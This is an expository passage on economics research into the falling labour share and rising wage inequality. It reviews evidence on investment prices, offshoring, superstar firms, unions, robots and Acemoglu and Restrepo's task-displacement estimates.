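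Most other estimates of σ are below one. Karabarbounis and Neiman got a higher figure by comparing long-run trends across countries, and found that labour shares fell more where the price of investment goods fell faster. The US evidence fits this pattern less well. Elsby and colleagues point out that the labour share fell fastest after 2000, when equipment prices were falling more slowly. Across industries, the link between falling equipment prices and falling labour shares was weak and, if anything, labour's share fell less where equipment prices fell faster. Labour shares also fell in developing economies, although investment goods prices fell much less there than in rich countries, according to a column on the policy site VoxEU.

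Capital-skill complementarity, described above, explains how cheaper machines can widen pay gaps, but the model built on it predicted a rising labour share. Karabarbounis and Neiman's main model has a single representative household, so it does not include differences in pay.

Dao, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Why Is Labor Receiving a Smaller Share of Global Income?*, got further by comparing 49 countries between 1991 and 2014 and allowing the effect of cheaper equipment to depend on how many jobs consisted of routine tasks. A 15 percent fall in the relative price of investment goods went with a fall in the labour share of 0.4 percentage points in countries with little routine work and 1.5 points in countries with a lot of it. This ties the explanation more closely to automation, because cheaper equipment lowers labour's share mainly where it can take over routine tasks. The researchers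 estimate that technology accounts for almost half of the fall in advanced economies, and global integration for about a quarter.

### Offshoring

When an American firm moves its most labour-intensive work abroad, its remaining US work uses more capital per worker, and labour's share of US income can fall. Elsby and colleagues measured each industry's import exposure as the extra value it would have to add if the United States made all its imports itself. Between 1993 and 2010, each extra percentage point of exposure went with a fall of 0.87 points in the industry's payroll share. They did not claim that this relationship was causal, but applied to every industry, it could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 points in the last row of the table.

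Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, gave good reason for that caution. They reproduced the correlation, but it vanished once they allowed for a general difference between manufacturing and other sectors. Manufacturing faces more imports than services do, and its labour share fell further, which is enough to produce the correlation. Within manufacturing, labour share did not fall more in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports, because their value added shrank more than their payrolls did.

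This is stronger evidence against import competition than against offshoring, because a firm that buys foreign components may face no foreign rival in its own market. Dao and colleagues found that total trade mattered little but that global value chains, in which countries make different parts of the same product, did matter. A rise in imported components equal to 4 percent of GDP was associated with a labour share 1.6 percentage points lower. They also explain how labour's share can fall in countries with plenty of workers, where standard trade theory predicts a rise. Work that is labour-intensive by American standards can be capital-intensive by the standards of the country that receives it, so moving it can lower labour's share in both places.

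Offshoring affects pay gaps in the same way as automation, so moving assembly and simple clerical work abroad makes pay more unequal.

### Superstar firms and higher markups

Autor and colleagues proposed that labour's share fell because business moved to firms that had always paid out less of their income to workers. In their model, a firm's labour share is

$$S_i = \frac{\alpha_L}{m_i}$$

where $\alpha_L$ depends on technology and $m_i$ is the markup, the firm's price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. The most efficient firms tend to have the highest markups and so the lowest labour shares. Suppose a dominant firm pays workers 50 percent of the value it adds and its rivals pay 70. If the dominant firm grows from 30 to 50 percent of the industry, the industry's labour share falls from 64 to 60 percent, although no firm has cut its own labour share.

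Several changes could favour the leading firms. Customers can compare prices online, some products become more useful as more people use them, and large retailers such as Walmart can afford logistics software that would cost a small chain more than it saved.

US census data from 1982 to 2012 support much of this. Sales became more concentrated in all six sectors that Autor and colleagues studied, and labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, payroll's share of value added fell by 16.1 percentage points. A decline in this share at the average surviving firm accounted for only 2.9 points, and shifts in activity among surviving firms accounted for the other 13.2. The effects of firms entering and leaving cancelled out. In the other five sectors, payroll rose relative to sales at the average surviving firm.

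These figures do not rule out automation, though they are sometimes taken as evidence against it because automation might seem to imply a fall in labour's share inside each firm. The average gives a workshop with ten employees the same weight as a carmaker. If a few very large manufacturers automate, the average hardly moves, and the calculation assigns most of the change to shifts among firms. The same happens when a firm automates, cuts its prices and takes customers from its rivals. The census results therefore show that large firms matter a great deal, but not why their labour shares are low.

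Autor and colleagues call their estimates of how much rising concentration reduced the labour share "highly speculative". By these estimates, rising concentration can account for about half of the fall in payroll relative to sales outside finance, but in manufacturing it can account for only a tenth of the fall over the full 30 years.

*Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai, 2020) challenges the automation explanation more directly. Barkai estimated firms' capital costs by multiplying the value of their capital by the return that investors require. These costs had fallen as a share of value added, as had labour's share, while the share going to pure profit had grown. Automation should raise capital's share, because firms that replace workers with machines spend more on machines. But Barkai's result depends on a required return that nobody observes directly, and the *Micro-Aggregated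 Profit Share* estimates described earlier show pure profit as fairly steady.

Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger found that average markups at listed US companies had risen, but economists who accept that markups rose disagree about why. Some researchers blame weak enforcement of competition law. Autor and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because concentration also rose in Europe, where enforcement was stricter, and because productivity and patents grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. They accept that a firm that gained its position through fair competition may later use unfair means to protect it.

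The cause of the fall in the labour share matters more for living standards than its size. In Karabarbounis and Neiman's model, a decline caused by cheaper investment goods raises welfare substantially, while an equal decline caused by higher markups lowers it modestly. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their calculation assumes competitive markets, and they expect that the fall slowed real wage growth if market power caused it.

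Superstar firms and higher markups don't necessarily change workers' relative pay. In a simple model, a higher markup reduces all workers' pay in the same proportion, as in the first of the ten-worker cases above, and only the owners gain. Average pay did not fall in the manufacturing industries that became more concentrated. Pay gaps could still widen if dominant firms contract out their cleaning, catering and clerical work, because the contractors' employees don't get the higher wages that large firms pay. Autor and colleagues thought this likely but left it to future research.

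### Weaker unions

When unions weaken, workers lose some bargaining power, which could lower labour's share. It could also widen pay gaps, because most union members are not at the top of the pay scale.

The direct effect of union decline looks too small to explain most of the fall in the labour share. Elsby and colleagues report that the proportion of private-sector workers covered by a union contract fell from 14.6 to 7.7 percent between 1987 and 2011. In 1984, union members earned about 25 percent more than comparable workers. If 7 percent of workers lost a premium of that size and output did not change, average pay would fall by about 1.7 percent, lowering the payroll share by roughly one percentage point. The total effect may be larger, because the threat of a union can also raise pay at firms without one.

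Industry data do not settle whether the decline of unions lowered labour's share. Taken at face value, the relationship between falling union coverage and falling payroll shares could account for 1.5 points of the decline, but the estimate is imprecise and drops almost to zero after allowing for imports. Labour's share also fell in industries that never had many union members, and in countries where unions lost less ground than in the United States. The decline of unions may still have widened pay gaps, because unions could have had a greater effect on how employers divided pay among workers than on labour's total.

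### Measurement

Some of the decline may come from accounting. Matthew Rognlie argued in 2015 that the long-run rise in capital's net share came from housing. Housing cannot explain the declines that Karabarbounis and Neiman or Autor and colleagues found, because their data cover companies and leave out homeowners.

The argument that the decline reflects how statisticians count intellectual property is harder to dismiss. Suppose a company adds 100 dollars of value after deducting 5 dollars spent on another firm's software, and pays its workers 60. If statisticians treat the software as an investment instead of a running cost, value added rises to 105 and the labour share drops from 60 to 57 percent, though nobody's pay has changed. As firms spend more on software and research, the gap between the labour shares calculated in these two ways grows. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu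 Zheng argued that without this treatment the US labour share would have declined little. But Autor and colleagues note that payroll also fell relative to sales, which do not depend on how statisticians classify software.

The third correction counts as pay the income that owner-managers take as profit. This would make the fall in labour's share smaller. It would also make pay more unequal, because many of these owner-managers have high incomes. The two trends would therefore look less alike in size than they do in the official figures.

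Rising pay for top employees also hid part of the decline in the labour share. Elsby and colleagues calculated that the labour income of the bottom 99 percent of taxpayers fell from just above 60 percent of the total before the 1980s to about 50 percent in 2010. The overall labour share fell by less because the top 1 percent took home more pay.

### Which skill groups lost income

Dao and colleagues split labour's share of national income by workers' education, using data from 27 advanced and 10 emerging economies between 1995 and 2009. The share going to workers with higher education rose, while the shares of middle-skilled workers (who had finished secondary school) and low-skilled workers (who had not) fell.

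These are shares for whole groups, so they change when the groups change size. Low-skilled workers' share fell mainly because fewer people left school early. Technology and global value chains clearly reduced middle-skilled workers' share, especially in Austria, Germany and the United States. Dao and colleagues also compared industries, allowing for changes in the hours each group worked, and found that technology had a very similar effect on the middle group. This suggests that the group lost income through lower relative wages or moves to worse-paid jobs, and not only through fewer hours.

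Other studies divide the winners and losers differently. The OECD's *Labour share developments over the past two decades* found that technology had reduced labour's share much less for high-skilled workers, and IZA World of Labor's *Understanding the global decline in the labor income share* describes a fall for the low-skilled and a rise for the high-skilled. The highly educated did best in all three studies. The result for the middle group is the most useful for judging automation, because these workers did much of the routine work in offices and factories.

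### Britain, the post-war decades and the years since 1980

British industrialisation is the best-known earlier case of a rising capital share. The economic historian Robert Allen calls its early decades "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Allen estimates that output per worker grew by more than a third between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. From the middle of the century, wages rose in line with productivity.

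Allen compares workers with owners, which does not show that pay became more unequal among workers. The new textile machines took work from skilled artisans, as Restrepo notes, so their direct effect would have been to narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled pay. Total income could still become more unequal because profits went to so few people.

In the United States after the Second World War, pay gaps changed a great deal while the labour share barely moved. After 1980 the timing is hard to explain with a single cause, because the college premium rose fastest in the 1980s and the labour share fell fastest after 2000. Two series that each trend in one direction for 40 years will be strongly correlated even if they moved at different times. A single cause could still explain both, for example if automation lowered the labour share from the start and new tasks or rising pay at the top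 hid the effect. Showing this would take evidence beyond the correlation.

The fall may also be less widespread than it appeared in the early global figures. Autor and Kausik find that the labour share rose slightly, on average, in eleven other rich countries between 1995 and 2021.

### Comparisons across countries

In *Capital Shares and Income Inequality*, Bengtsson and Waldenström (2018) assembled capital shares for 21 countries, some reaching back to the mid-19th century, and compared them with top income shares in 16 countries. The rich received more of total income where capital's share was higher. This link grew stronger over the 20th century. It was strongest in English-speaking countries and at the very top of the income distribution.

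They measured total income, so ownership alone could produce this result. Bengtsson and Waldenström set out the condition under which a higher capital share raises inequality:

$$s_K > \frac{1-\rho q}{1+q^2-2\rho q}$$

Here $s_K$ is the capital share, q is the spread of capital income divided by the spread of pay, and ρ is the correlation between the two. If capital income is twice as spread out as pay and uncorrelated with it, a rise in the capital share increases inequality whenever that share is above one fifth. In a pure class society, where workers own nothing and owners do no work, ρ is −1 and the threshold is one third. The gross capital share in the United States is above both thresholds.

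Dao and colleagues plotted labour shares against Gini coefficients, again for total income. Within countries, a labour share one percentage point lower went with a Gini coefficient about 0.3 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. They describe the association as strong, but the labour share accounted for only 6 to 13 percent of the variation in inequality, depending on the comparison. On Milanovic's figures for the United States, moving one point of income from labour to capital raises the Gini by up to 0.4 points even if relative pay stays the same. The 0.3-point difference is no larger than that, so it gives no sign of an additional effect through pay.

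Maura Francese and Carlos Mulas-Granados, who did the 43-country analysis mentioned earlier, also studied total income. They found that pay mattered much more than capital's share, but this does not show whether a rising capital share and widening pay gaps had the same cause.

Correlations like these support the view that total income tends to be more unequal where capital's share is higher. They cannot show what caused the changes in pay, because automation, offshoring and weaker unions would each lower labour's share and widen pay gaps, while higher markups could lower labour's share without widening pay gaps. Separating these causes requires comparing workers who faced different amounts of automation while accounting for imports, markups and unions in their industries, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did.

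## What robots did to pay in firms and regions (2017–2023)

Researchers could make such comparisons for industrial robots because the International Federation of Robotics had surveyed robot suppliers every year about their sales to each industry and country. The federation counts only machines that work without a human operator and that firms can reprogram for different jobs, such as welding, painting or packaging, so it excludes conveyor belts. Between 1993 and 2007, the stock of robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled, adding about one robot per thousand workers in the United States and 1.6 in western Europe.

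### Industries with more robots

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels used these counts to compare industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Thriving industries might buy more robots, so the researchers used the fact that robots suit some tasks, such as reaching and picking things up, better than others. Industries with more of these tasks had more reason to automate, whether or not they were thriving. Graetz and Michaels found that robots raised productivity and average wages and had no clear effect on total employment. Low-skilled workers lost hours and part of their share of the wage bill, middle-skilled workers lost less, and employment of high-skilled workers did not change significantly.

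Sources disagree about how robots affected the labour share in these data. The World Economic Forum's *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), a summary of the early results, reports no significant effect. Restrepo infers a very large fall, because pay rose much less than value added. Moving an industry from no robots to the level in car manufacturing raised value added per worker by 66 to 100 log points but average wages by only 10. These figures imply that the labour share fell by 56 to 90 log points, or 43 to 59 percent. A fall that large is hard to believe, and the direct estimate did not find it. The cross-country data provide stronger evidence of losses for low-skilled workers than for labour as a whole.

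The evidence on labour shares is clearer for US industries. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) found that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in an industry's labour share between 1992 and 2007. Restrepo's later review gives a smaller figure of 5 points for ten robots, or 0.5 points each. Output grew in the industries that adopted more robots, while employment shrank. These are correlations across just 19 industries, but the industries that bought the most robots were not generally the ones most exposed to Chinese imports or offshoring, which makes those explanations less likely.

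### US commuting zones

To study pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they predicted the number from the local mix of industries:

$$\text{Exposure}_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci}\,R_i$$

Here $\ell_{ci}$ is industry i's share of employment in zone c in 1970, before robots spread, and $R_i$ is the rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry, adjusted for the industry's growth. If a tenth of a zone's jobs are in car-making and the industry gains 20 robots per thousand workers, car-making adds 2 robots per thousand workers to the zone's exposure. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured $R_i$ in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics. This excludes robot purchases prompted by purely American problems, such as worsening labour relations.

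Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's average hourly wage by 0.77 percent relative to other zones, and the share of its population in work by 0.39 percentage points. Between 1990 and 2014, the wage effect was about 40 percent larger and the employment effect about 40 percent smaller, perhaps because wages were still adjusting. The exposed zones had not followed a different trend from other zones between 1970 and 1990.

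The losses made pay in these regions more unequal by lowering it at the bottom, while pay at the top did not rise. Wages fell significantly only below the 35th percentile of the wage distribution. Among workers without a degree, the losses reached the 85th percentile, while among graduates they affected only the bottom 15 percent. The lost jobs were mainly those of machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials. Even workers with master's degrees and doctorates did not gain, which surprised Acemoglu and Restrepo. This also fits poorly with capital-skill complementarity, in which more equipment should raise the pay of the highly skilled.

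Car-making's share of local jobs accounts for two-thirds of the variation in exposure to robots. This is a weakness in the design, because something else that hurt car towns could look like an effect of robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated robots in car-making from robots in other industries, the wage effects were similar, although the estimate for the other industries was less precise.

### German regions

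Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, and its regions adjusted differently. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applies much the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014, using social security records that follow individual workers from job to job. Each additional robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and added about 2 jobs elsewhere, mostly in services that firms buy from other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security. Total employment did not change. One more robot per thousand workers lowered manufacturing pay by 0.11 percent and raised pay in other sectors by 0.09 percent. Pay overall fell by 0.04 percent, about a twentieth of the American effect. Most of these estimates are imprecise. In the fullest version of the analysis, neither the loss of factory jobs nor the gain in services is clearly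 different from zero once the margins of error account for similar shocks hitting regions with similar industries.

Records of individual workers in Germany show that managers and technical scientists gained from robots, while machine operators lost. Workers whose employer kept them moved into new tasks in the same plant and earned more, but those who had to leave their plant or industry suffered lasting losses. Much of the adjustment fell on young people, who started their careers in services instead of factories and more often chose university over vocational training. Dauth and colleagues found little difference in robots' effects on workers with and without a degree. The gaps that robots widened were between similar manufacturing workers, so they would not appear in the college premium.

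In *German Robots*, an earlier version of this research, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues concluded that robots had raised productivity but not wages, and so had contributed to the fall in labour's share of income. They also found that workers who kept their jobs accepted lower wages in exchange for job security, the opposite of the 2021 result. The finding that jobs moved from factories to services is therefore more reliable than any precise figure for pay.

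Restrepo suggests that robots displaced similar numbers of factory workers in both countries but that German regions kept more of the productivity gains, possibly because firms that build and install robots expanded there. Labour institutions may also matter, since German job losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions.

### From regions to the nation

A regional comparison cannot measure effects that robots have on every region at once. If robots make cars cheaper, people in zones without robots can buy more, and shareholders across the country receive the extra profits. Suppose these gains raise real wages by 1 percent everywhere, while robots lower wages by 0.77 percent in the exposed zone. Workers there end up 0.23 percent better off, but the comparison between zones still shows a loss of 0.77 percent. It would show the same loss if there were no gains anywhere and wages in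 the exposed zone fell by 0.77 percent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the national effect by adding a model of trade between zones. They assumed, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of automated tasks by 30 percent. In the model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages nationally by 0.42 percent and raises capital income by 1.87 percent. These national figures are much less certain than the regional estimates. In their 2017 working paper, they had put the wage effect between 0.25 and 0.5 percent.

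### Why firms with robots hire more people

Studies of individual firms find that those that buy robots usually grow, which seems to contradict the regional results. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo compared French manufacturers that used robots with those that did not, over the period 2011 to 2014. According to Restrepo's review, the robot users' value added rose by 20 percent and their employment by 10 percent, while average wages did not change. Their wage bill therefore grew half as fast as their value added, and their labour share fell by about 10 percent, or 4.3 percentage points.

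Anders Humlum found almost the same pattern among Danish manufacturers that adopted robots. Their sales rose by 20 percent, employment rose by 10 percent and the labour share fell by 10 percent. Danish records, which include each worker's occupation, also show that within five years of adoption, the share of the firm's wage payments going to production workers such as welders and assemblers had fallen by 20 percent. In Spain, Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found a similar rise in employment and a 6.5-percentage-point fall in the labour share.

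A firm can grow in this way by taking customers from its rivals, and both the French and the Spanish studies found that it did. Restrepo's version of the task model separates the two effects. At given wages, employment and sales change by

$$\Delta \ln \ell = (\varepsilon - \lambda)\,\Delta \ln TFP - d$$

$$\Delta \ln (\text{sales}) = (\varepsilon - 1)\,\Delta \ln TFP$$

As before, d is task displacement and λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The new term, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1 percent. It is high for a single firm, because buyers can easily switch to it from a competitor, and much lower for a whole industry.

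Suppose robots take over 10 percent of workers' tasks and raise productivity by 2 percent, with λ at 0.5. If only one firm adopts them and its ε is 10, its sales rise by 18 percent and its employment by 9 percent. If every firm in the industry adopts them and the industry's ε is 1, sales do not change and employment falls by 9 percent. The labour share falls by 9 percent in both cases. Firm studies can therefore measure how robots change an adopter's labour share, but the jobs they count may have come from the adopter's competitors.

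The direction of causation is also uncertain, because firms that adopt robots may have been growing faster already or may buy them when demand is high. A growing payroll does not protect existing staff either. James Bessen, Maarten Goos and colleagues studied Dutch firms that suddenly spent heavily on automation and found that, over the next five years, the firms' existing workers lost a total of about 10 percent of a year's income relative to comparable workers.

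Robots could also contribute to the superstar effect described above by making the leading firms larger. *Robots and the Rise of European Superstar Firms* (2019) found that they did so in European manufacturing and moved income from wages to profits.

### Investment that left the labour share unchanged

Several careful studies found no fall in the labour share. Philippe Aghion, Céline Antonin and colleagues studied French manufacturers that imported automation equipment. When a foreign supplier became more productive, its existing customers bought more machines for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Employment rose in both the firms and their industries, but the labour share did not change, and neither did the share of wages going to production workers and workers without degrees. In Finland, Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri studied a programme that subsidised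 specialised machinery. The firms' sales and employment grew, while their labour shares and mix of workers stayed the same. E. Mark Curtis and colleagues found a similar result for US firms that received tax breaks on new equipment between 2001 and 2011.

| Country | Investment | Employment at the firm | Labour share | Mix of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo) | Robots | +10% | −10% | Fewer in production |
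| Denmark (Humlum) | Robots | +10% | −10% | Production workers' share of pay −20% |
| France (Aghion and colleagues) | Imported automation equipment | Rose | No change | No change |
| Finland (Hirvonen and colleagues) | Subsidised machinery | Rose | No change | No change |
| United States (Curtis and colleagues) | Equipment with tax breaks | Rose | No change | No change |

Restrepo replies that these firms were mostly expanding or upgrading machinery they already used, or buying machines to make new products, rather than automating more tasks. Some independent evidence supports this. The Finnish subsidies went largely to machines for making new products, and the French firms were already customers of the suppliers whose productivity improved.

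This reply risks being circular, though, because Restrepo proposes to test whether a technology counts as automation by checking whether the labour share falls where firms adopt it. If researchers relied on that test alone, no result could contradict the theory. The reply also fits poorly with his own French study, which could not distinguish a firm's first robots from its later ones and still found a falling labour share. Aghion and colleagues argue instead that lower costs brought in enough new business to outweigh the displacement, partly because French firms sell on world markets. This could explain why employment grew, but not why the labour share stayed the same.

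A Chinese programme is a useful comparison with the Finnish one because it subsidised robots and computer-controlled machine tools, which are designed to replace manual work. Hong Cheng and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent subsidy lowered firms' labour shares by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. Together, the studies suggest that the type of machine a firm buys matters more than how much it spends.

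### The Economic Policy Institute's objection

In 2017, Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens responded to the working paper with the best-known criticism of this research, the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on*. They accept the regional estimates as high-quality work but deny that automation caused American inequality. They blame policies that weakened unions, labour standards and the pursuit of full employment. The institute campaigns to reverse those policies.

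Mishel and Bivens object first to the national figures, which come from a model that assumes full employment and perfectly competitive labour markets. They concede that dropping these assumptions could make the estimated harm from robots larger or smaller. In the published article, Acemoglu and Restrepo kept the model but advised more caution about the national figures than about the regional ones.

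Robots alone were too few to matter much. The working paper's highest estimate was 670,000 jobs lost over 17 years, or about 40,000 a year, and its estimate of jobs lost to Chinese imports was about three times as large. The effect on pay was small too. Even if the whole average wage loss of 0.77 percent had fallen on the lowest-paid 35 percent of workers, their pay would have dropped by only about 2.2 percent, raising a 90/10 pay ratio of 4.6 to about 4.7.

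In the same regressions, other capital, including information technology, had neutral or positive effects on jobs and wages. Mishel and Bivens conclude that automation as a whole was good for workers. But most capital does not take over tasks, a point central to the task model, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of capital that does.

Their argument from timing is harder to answer. Investment and productivity grew quickly from the late 1940s to the early 1970s and again in the late 1990s, when wage gains were widely shared. After 2002, growth in capital, software and productivity all slowed, yet the gap between top pay and other pay kept widening. The years from 1973 to 1995 fit their account less well. They say that indicators of automation fell in this period, but in their own figures the capital stock grew almost as fast as before, and software grew by 16.4 percent a year,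 slightly faster than in the boom that followed.

So-so automation also weakens the argument, because it can widen pay gaps without raising productivity much. This makes direct measures of automation essential, but they are still poor. Restrepo acknowledges that researchers cannot yet say whether automation has sped up since the 1980s. The evidence described above for an acceleration after 1987 is indirect.

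Mishel and Bivens also note that low-wage occupations grew after 1999 while their pay lagged. Between 1999 and 2016, wages rose by about 2 percent at the 20th and 30th percentiles and by 17 percent at the 90th. They argue that if technology had increased demand for low-wage work, employers would have had to raise pay. However, displaced factory and office workers looking for service jobs would also produce this pattern, by increasing employment there and holding wages down. Automation is a much weaker explanation for their remaining point, the doubling of the top 1 percent's share of income and wages between 1979 and 2007, which they attribute to finance and executive pay.

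### Measuring both parts of the link

No single type of study can test well both whether automation raises the capital share and whether it widens pay gaps. Firm data are good for testing the first. Robots lowered the labour share of the firms that adopted them in several countries, although specialised machinery often did not. Firm data are less useful for testing the second, because a firm that buys robots has to pay its remaining welders roughly what other firms pay theirs. If robots reduce the demand for welders, their pay falls at every firm that employs them, and a comparison between firms will not detect it. The Danish records can, however, show that the same robots lowered labour's share and shifted the firm's demand away from production workers.

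The change in pay can be seen in regional data. In the United States, losses were concentrated among low-paid workers. In Germany, services absorbed much of the shock, and gaps opened between occupations and between workers who kept their jobs and those who lost them. The evidence therefore supports both parts of the link for robots, the first more firmly than the second, but does not establish that automation drove the national rise in pay inequality. Testing that requires comparing groups of workers nationwide and counting specialised machinery and software as well as robots.

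## Measuring automation's effect on US pay gaps, 1980–2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* and its supplement, divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race and whether they were immigrants. One group, for example, consists of US-born white men in a certain age range who stopped at high school. They estimated how many tasks each group had lost to automation and checked whether the groups that lost more had fallen behind in pay between 1980 and 2016. They concluded that this loss of tasks explains 50 to 70 percent of the differences in pay growth between groups.

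In their 2022 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred lost tasks from falls in industries' labour shares, as they had in their earlier estimates of displacement since 1947. They therefore used changes in how industries divide income between labour and capital to predict changes in pay gaps. This makes the study an unusually direct test of the link between the two, but its results depend on automation having caused the falls in the labour share.

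### From an industry's labour share to a group's tasks

The labour share data cover 49 industries between 1987 and 2016. To estimate from these data how much automation affected each group of workers, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines take over only routine tasks and that, within an industry, machines take over the same proportion of every group's routine tasks. They count an occupation as routine if it ranks in the top 30 percent on an index of routine work.

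Suppose routine jobs account for 40 percent of all pay in an industry, and machines take over half of the routine tasks. Workers as a whole lose 20 percent of their tasks, and the labour share falls by 20 percent, for example from 65 to 52 percent of value added. A group that earns 60 percent of its pay in that industry from routine jobs loses 30 percent of its tasks there. The group's relative routine specialisation is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5, and its loss is 1.5 times the fall in the industry's labour share. Researchers can therefore estimate the loss from the labour share and the group's mix of jobs, without observing the tasks.

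A group's total displacement adds up these losses over all the industries in which it works:

$$d_g = \sum_i \omega_{gi}\; r_{gi}\,\left(-\Delta \ln s_{L,i}\right)$$

Here $\omega_{gi}$ is the share of group g's pay that comes from industry i, $r_{gi}$ is the group's relative routine specialisation in that industry, and the last term is the proportional fall in the industry's labour share.

If the group in the example earns 60 percent of its pay in that industry, the industry contributes 0.60 × 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.18 to its displacement. It earns the other 40 percent in an industry where the labour share fell by 5 percent and where the group does relatively little routine work, with a specialisation of 0.5. That adds 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.01. The group's total displacement is 0.19, or 19 percent.

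The next step is to estimate how pay changes with displacement:

$$\Delta \ln w_g = \beta\, d_g + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

A typical estimate of β, from a version with several controls, is −1.36. At that value, displacement of 19 percent lowers the group's pay by about 26 log points, or 23 percent, relative to a group that lost no tasks. A second group that worked in the same two industries in the same proportions, but had a routine specialisation of 0.5 in both, would have displacement of 7 percent and a relative loss of about 10 log points. The study therefore compares workers who do different jobs in the same industries, as well as workers in different industries.

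These losses are relative, as in the regional comparisons of robots, so they do not show whether automation made any group poorer in absolute terms.

The formula also simplifies the task model by setting λ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to one. At other values, each industry's contribution must be divided by $1 + (\lambda - 1)\,s_L\,\pi$, where π is the cost saving from automation. With λ at 0.5, a labour share of 60 percent and a cost saving of 30 percent, the divisor is 0.91, and displacement of 19 percent becomes 21 percent. The change in λ hardly affects the results. But the model also predicts that β equals −1/λ if displaced workers do not compete for other groups' tasks, so β should be −1 when λ is one. Most estimates are more negative than that, which suggests that tasks are complements. With λ at 0.5, the model predicts a β of −2, and the corresponding estimates lie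 between about −1.2 and −1.6. Ripple effects could account for the difference by spreading part of the loss to other groups.

### Pay, employment and education

The raw differences between groups are large. The table sorts workers into fifths by how many of their tasks they lost.

| Workers, by task displacement | Tasks lost | Change in real hourly pay, 1980–2016 | Change in employment rate (points) | College graduates | Men |
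|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least displaced fifth | 4.8% | +26.5% | 0.0 | 87% | 80% |
| Second fifth | 15.5% | +5.9% | −0.8 | 2% | 62% |
| Third fifth | 21.0% | +3.1% | −3.7 | Under 1% | 55% |
| Fourth fifth | 25.0% | −5.1% | −8.7 | Under 1% | 66% |
| Most displaced fifth | 28.9% | −12.0% | −16.2 | Under 1% | 99% |

The least displaced workers earned about 1.7 times as much per hour as the most displaced in 1980 and about 2.5 times as much in 2016. Automation could widen pay gaps, rather than narrow them as in some of the examples above, because the workers who lost the most tasks were already among the lower paid. The share of people in work did not change in the least displaced fifth but fell by 16 percentage points in the most displaced fifth, so lower pay was only part of what the most displaced groups lost.

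The table also shows that nearly all college graduates are in the least displaced fifth, so comparing that fifth with the rest is close to comparing people with and without degrees. This makes automation's effect hard to isolate, because any other change that favoured graduates would produce a similar gap.

The other four fifths contain hardly any graduates, and the pattern holds among them too. From the second fifth to the last, displacement rises by 13 points and pay growth falls by 18, or about 1.3 points for each point of displacement. This is close to the estimate of −1.36. The comparison is crude, though, because the last fifth is almost entirely men, whose pay grew more slowly than women's in this period for other reasons too. The full regressions allow for sex and education separately.

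Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested displacement against skill-biased technical change, the older explanation that technology raises demand for educated workers as such. Without displacement in the equation, people with postgraduate degrees gained 50 log points in pay relative to high school graduates, and those with only a bachelor's degree gained 37. When displacement is included, these figures fall to 3 and −3 log points, and the share of variation in pay growth explained by education falls from 75 percent to 4 percent. The regressions also allow for changes in the supply of each type of worker, the main force in Katz and Murphy's account.

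On this evidence, a degree became more valuable largely because it kept people out of routine jobs in industries where labour's share of income was falling. With a stricter measure of displacement, explained below, education explains somewhat more. It accounts for 18 percent of the variation, and postgraduates keep an advantage of 14 log points. Because displacement and education overlap so much, the exact split between them is less reliable than the finding that displacement accounts for most of what education would otherwise explain.

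Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether the groups most displaced after 1980 were already in decline, and found that later displacement did not predict pay changes between 1950 and 1980. Whatever hurt these groups therefore began, or became much stronger, around 1980. That timing fits automation, but also anything else that changed around then.

### Other causes of falling labour shares

Like the earlier displacement estimates, the formula can count the effects of higher markups, offshoring and weaker unions as lost tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore compared the falls in labour shares with three direct measures of automation in each industry: growth in robots, in the use of dedicated machinery and in the use of specialised software. Together, they explain 45 percent of the variation in labour-share changes across the 49 industries. Software combined with either robots or machinery explains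 33 percent, so robots and machinery each explain some variation that the other two measures don't.

They then added rival explanations one at a time. Imported components, rising sales concentration, higher markups, Chinese import competition and a general increase in capital had no clear relationship with labour shares once the automation measures were included, and the part that automation explained stayed at 44 to 46 percent. Adding the decline of unions made the most difference, reducing that part to 40 percent. The estimate for robots was then no longer clearly different from zero, and the estimate for unions wasn't either, but those for machinery and software were. A regression on 49 industries can easily miss a moderate effect, so these results are evidence against the rival explanations as the main cause, but they don't show that those factors had no effect.

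These regressions leave more than half of the variation in labour shares unexplained. The stricter measure of displacement therefore uses only the part of each industry's labour-share change that the three automation measures predict. These measures serve as instruments, variables that isolate one source of change from the others. If an industry's labour share fell much further than its robots, machinery and software would suggest, the extra fall does not count as displacement. The method works only if industries that automated more did not also have larger increases in markups or other changes that lower labour's share. In most versions, the stricter measure gives estimates about as large as the original one.

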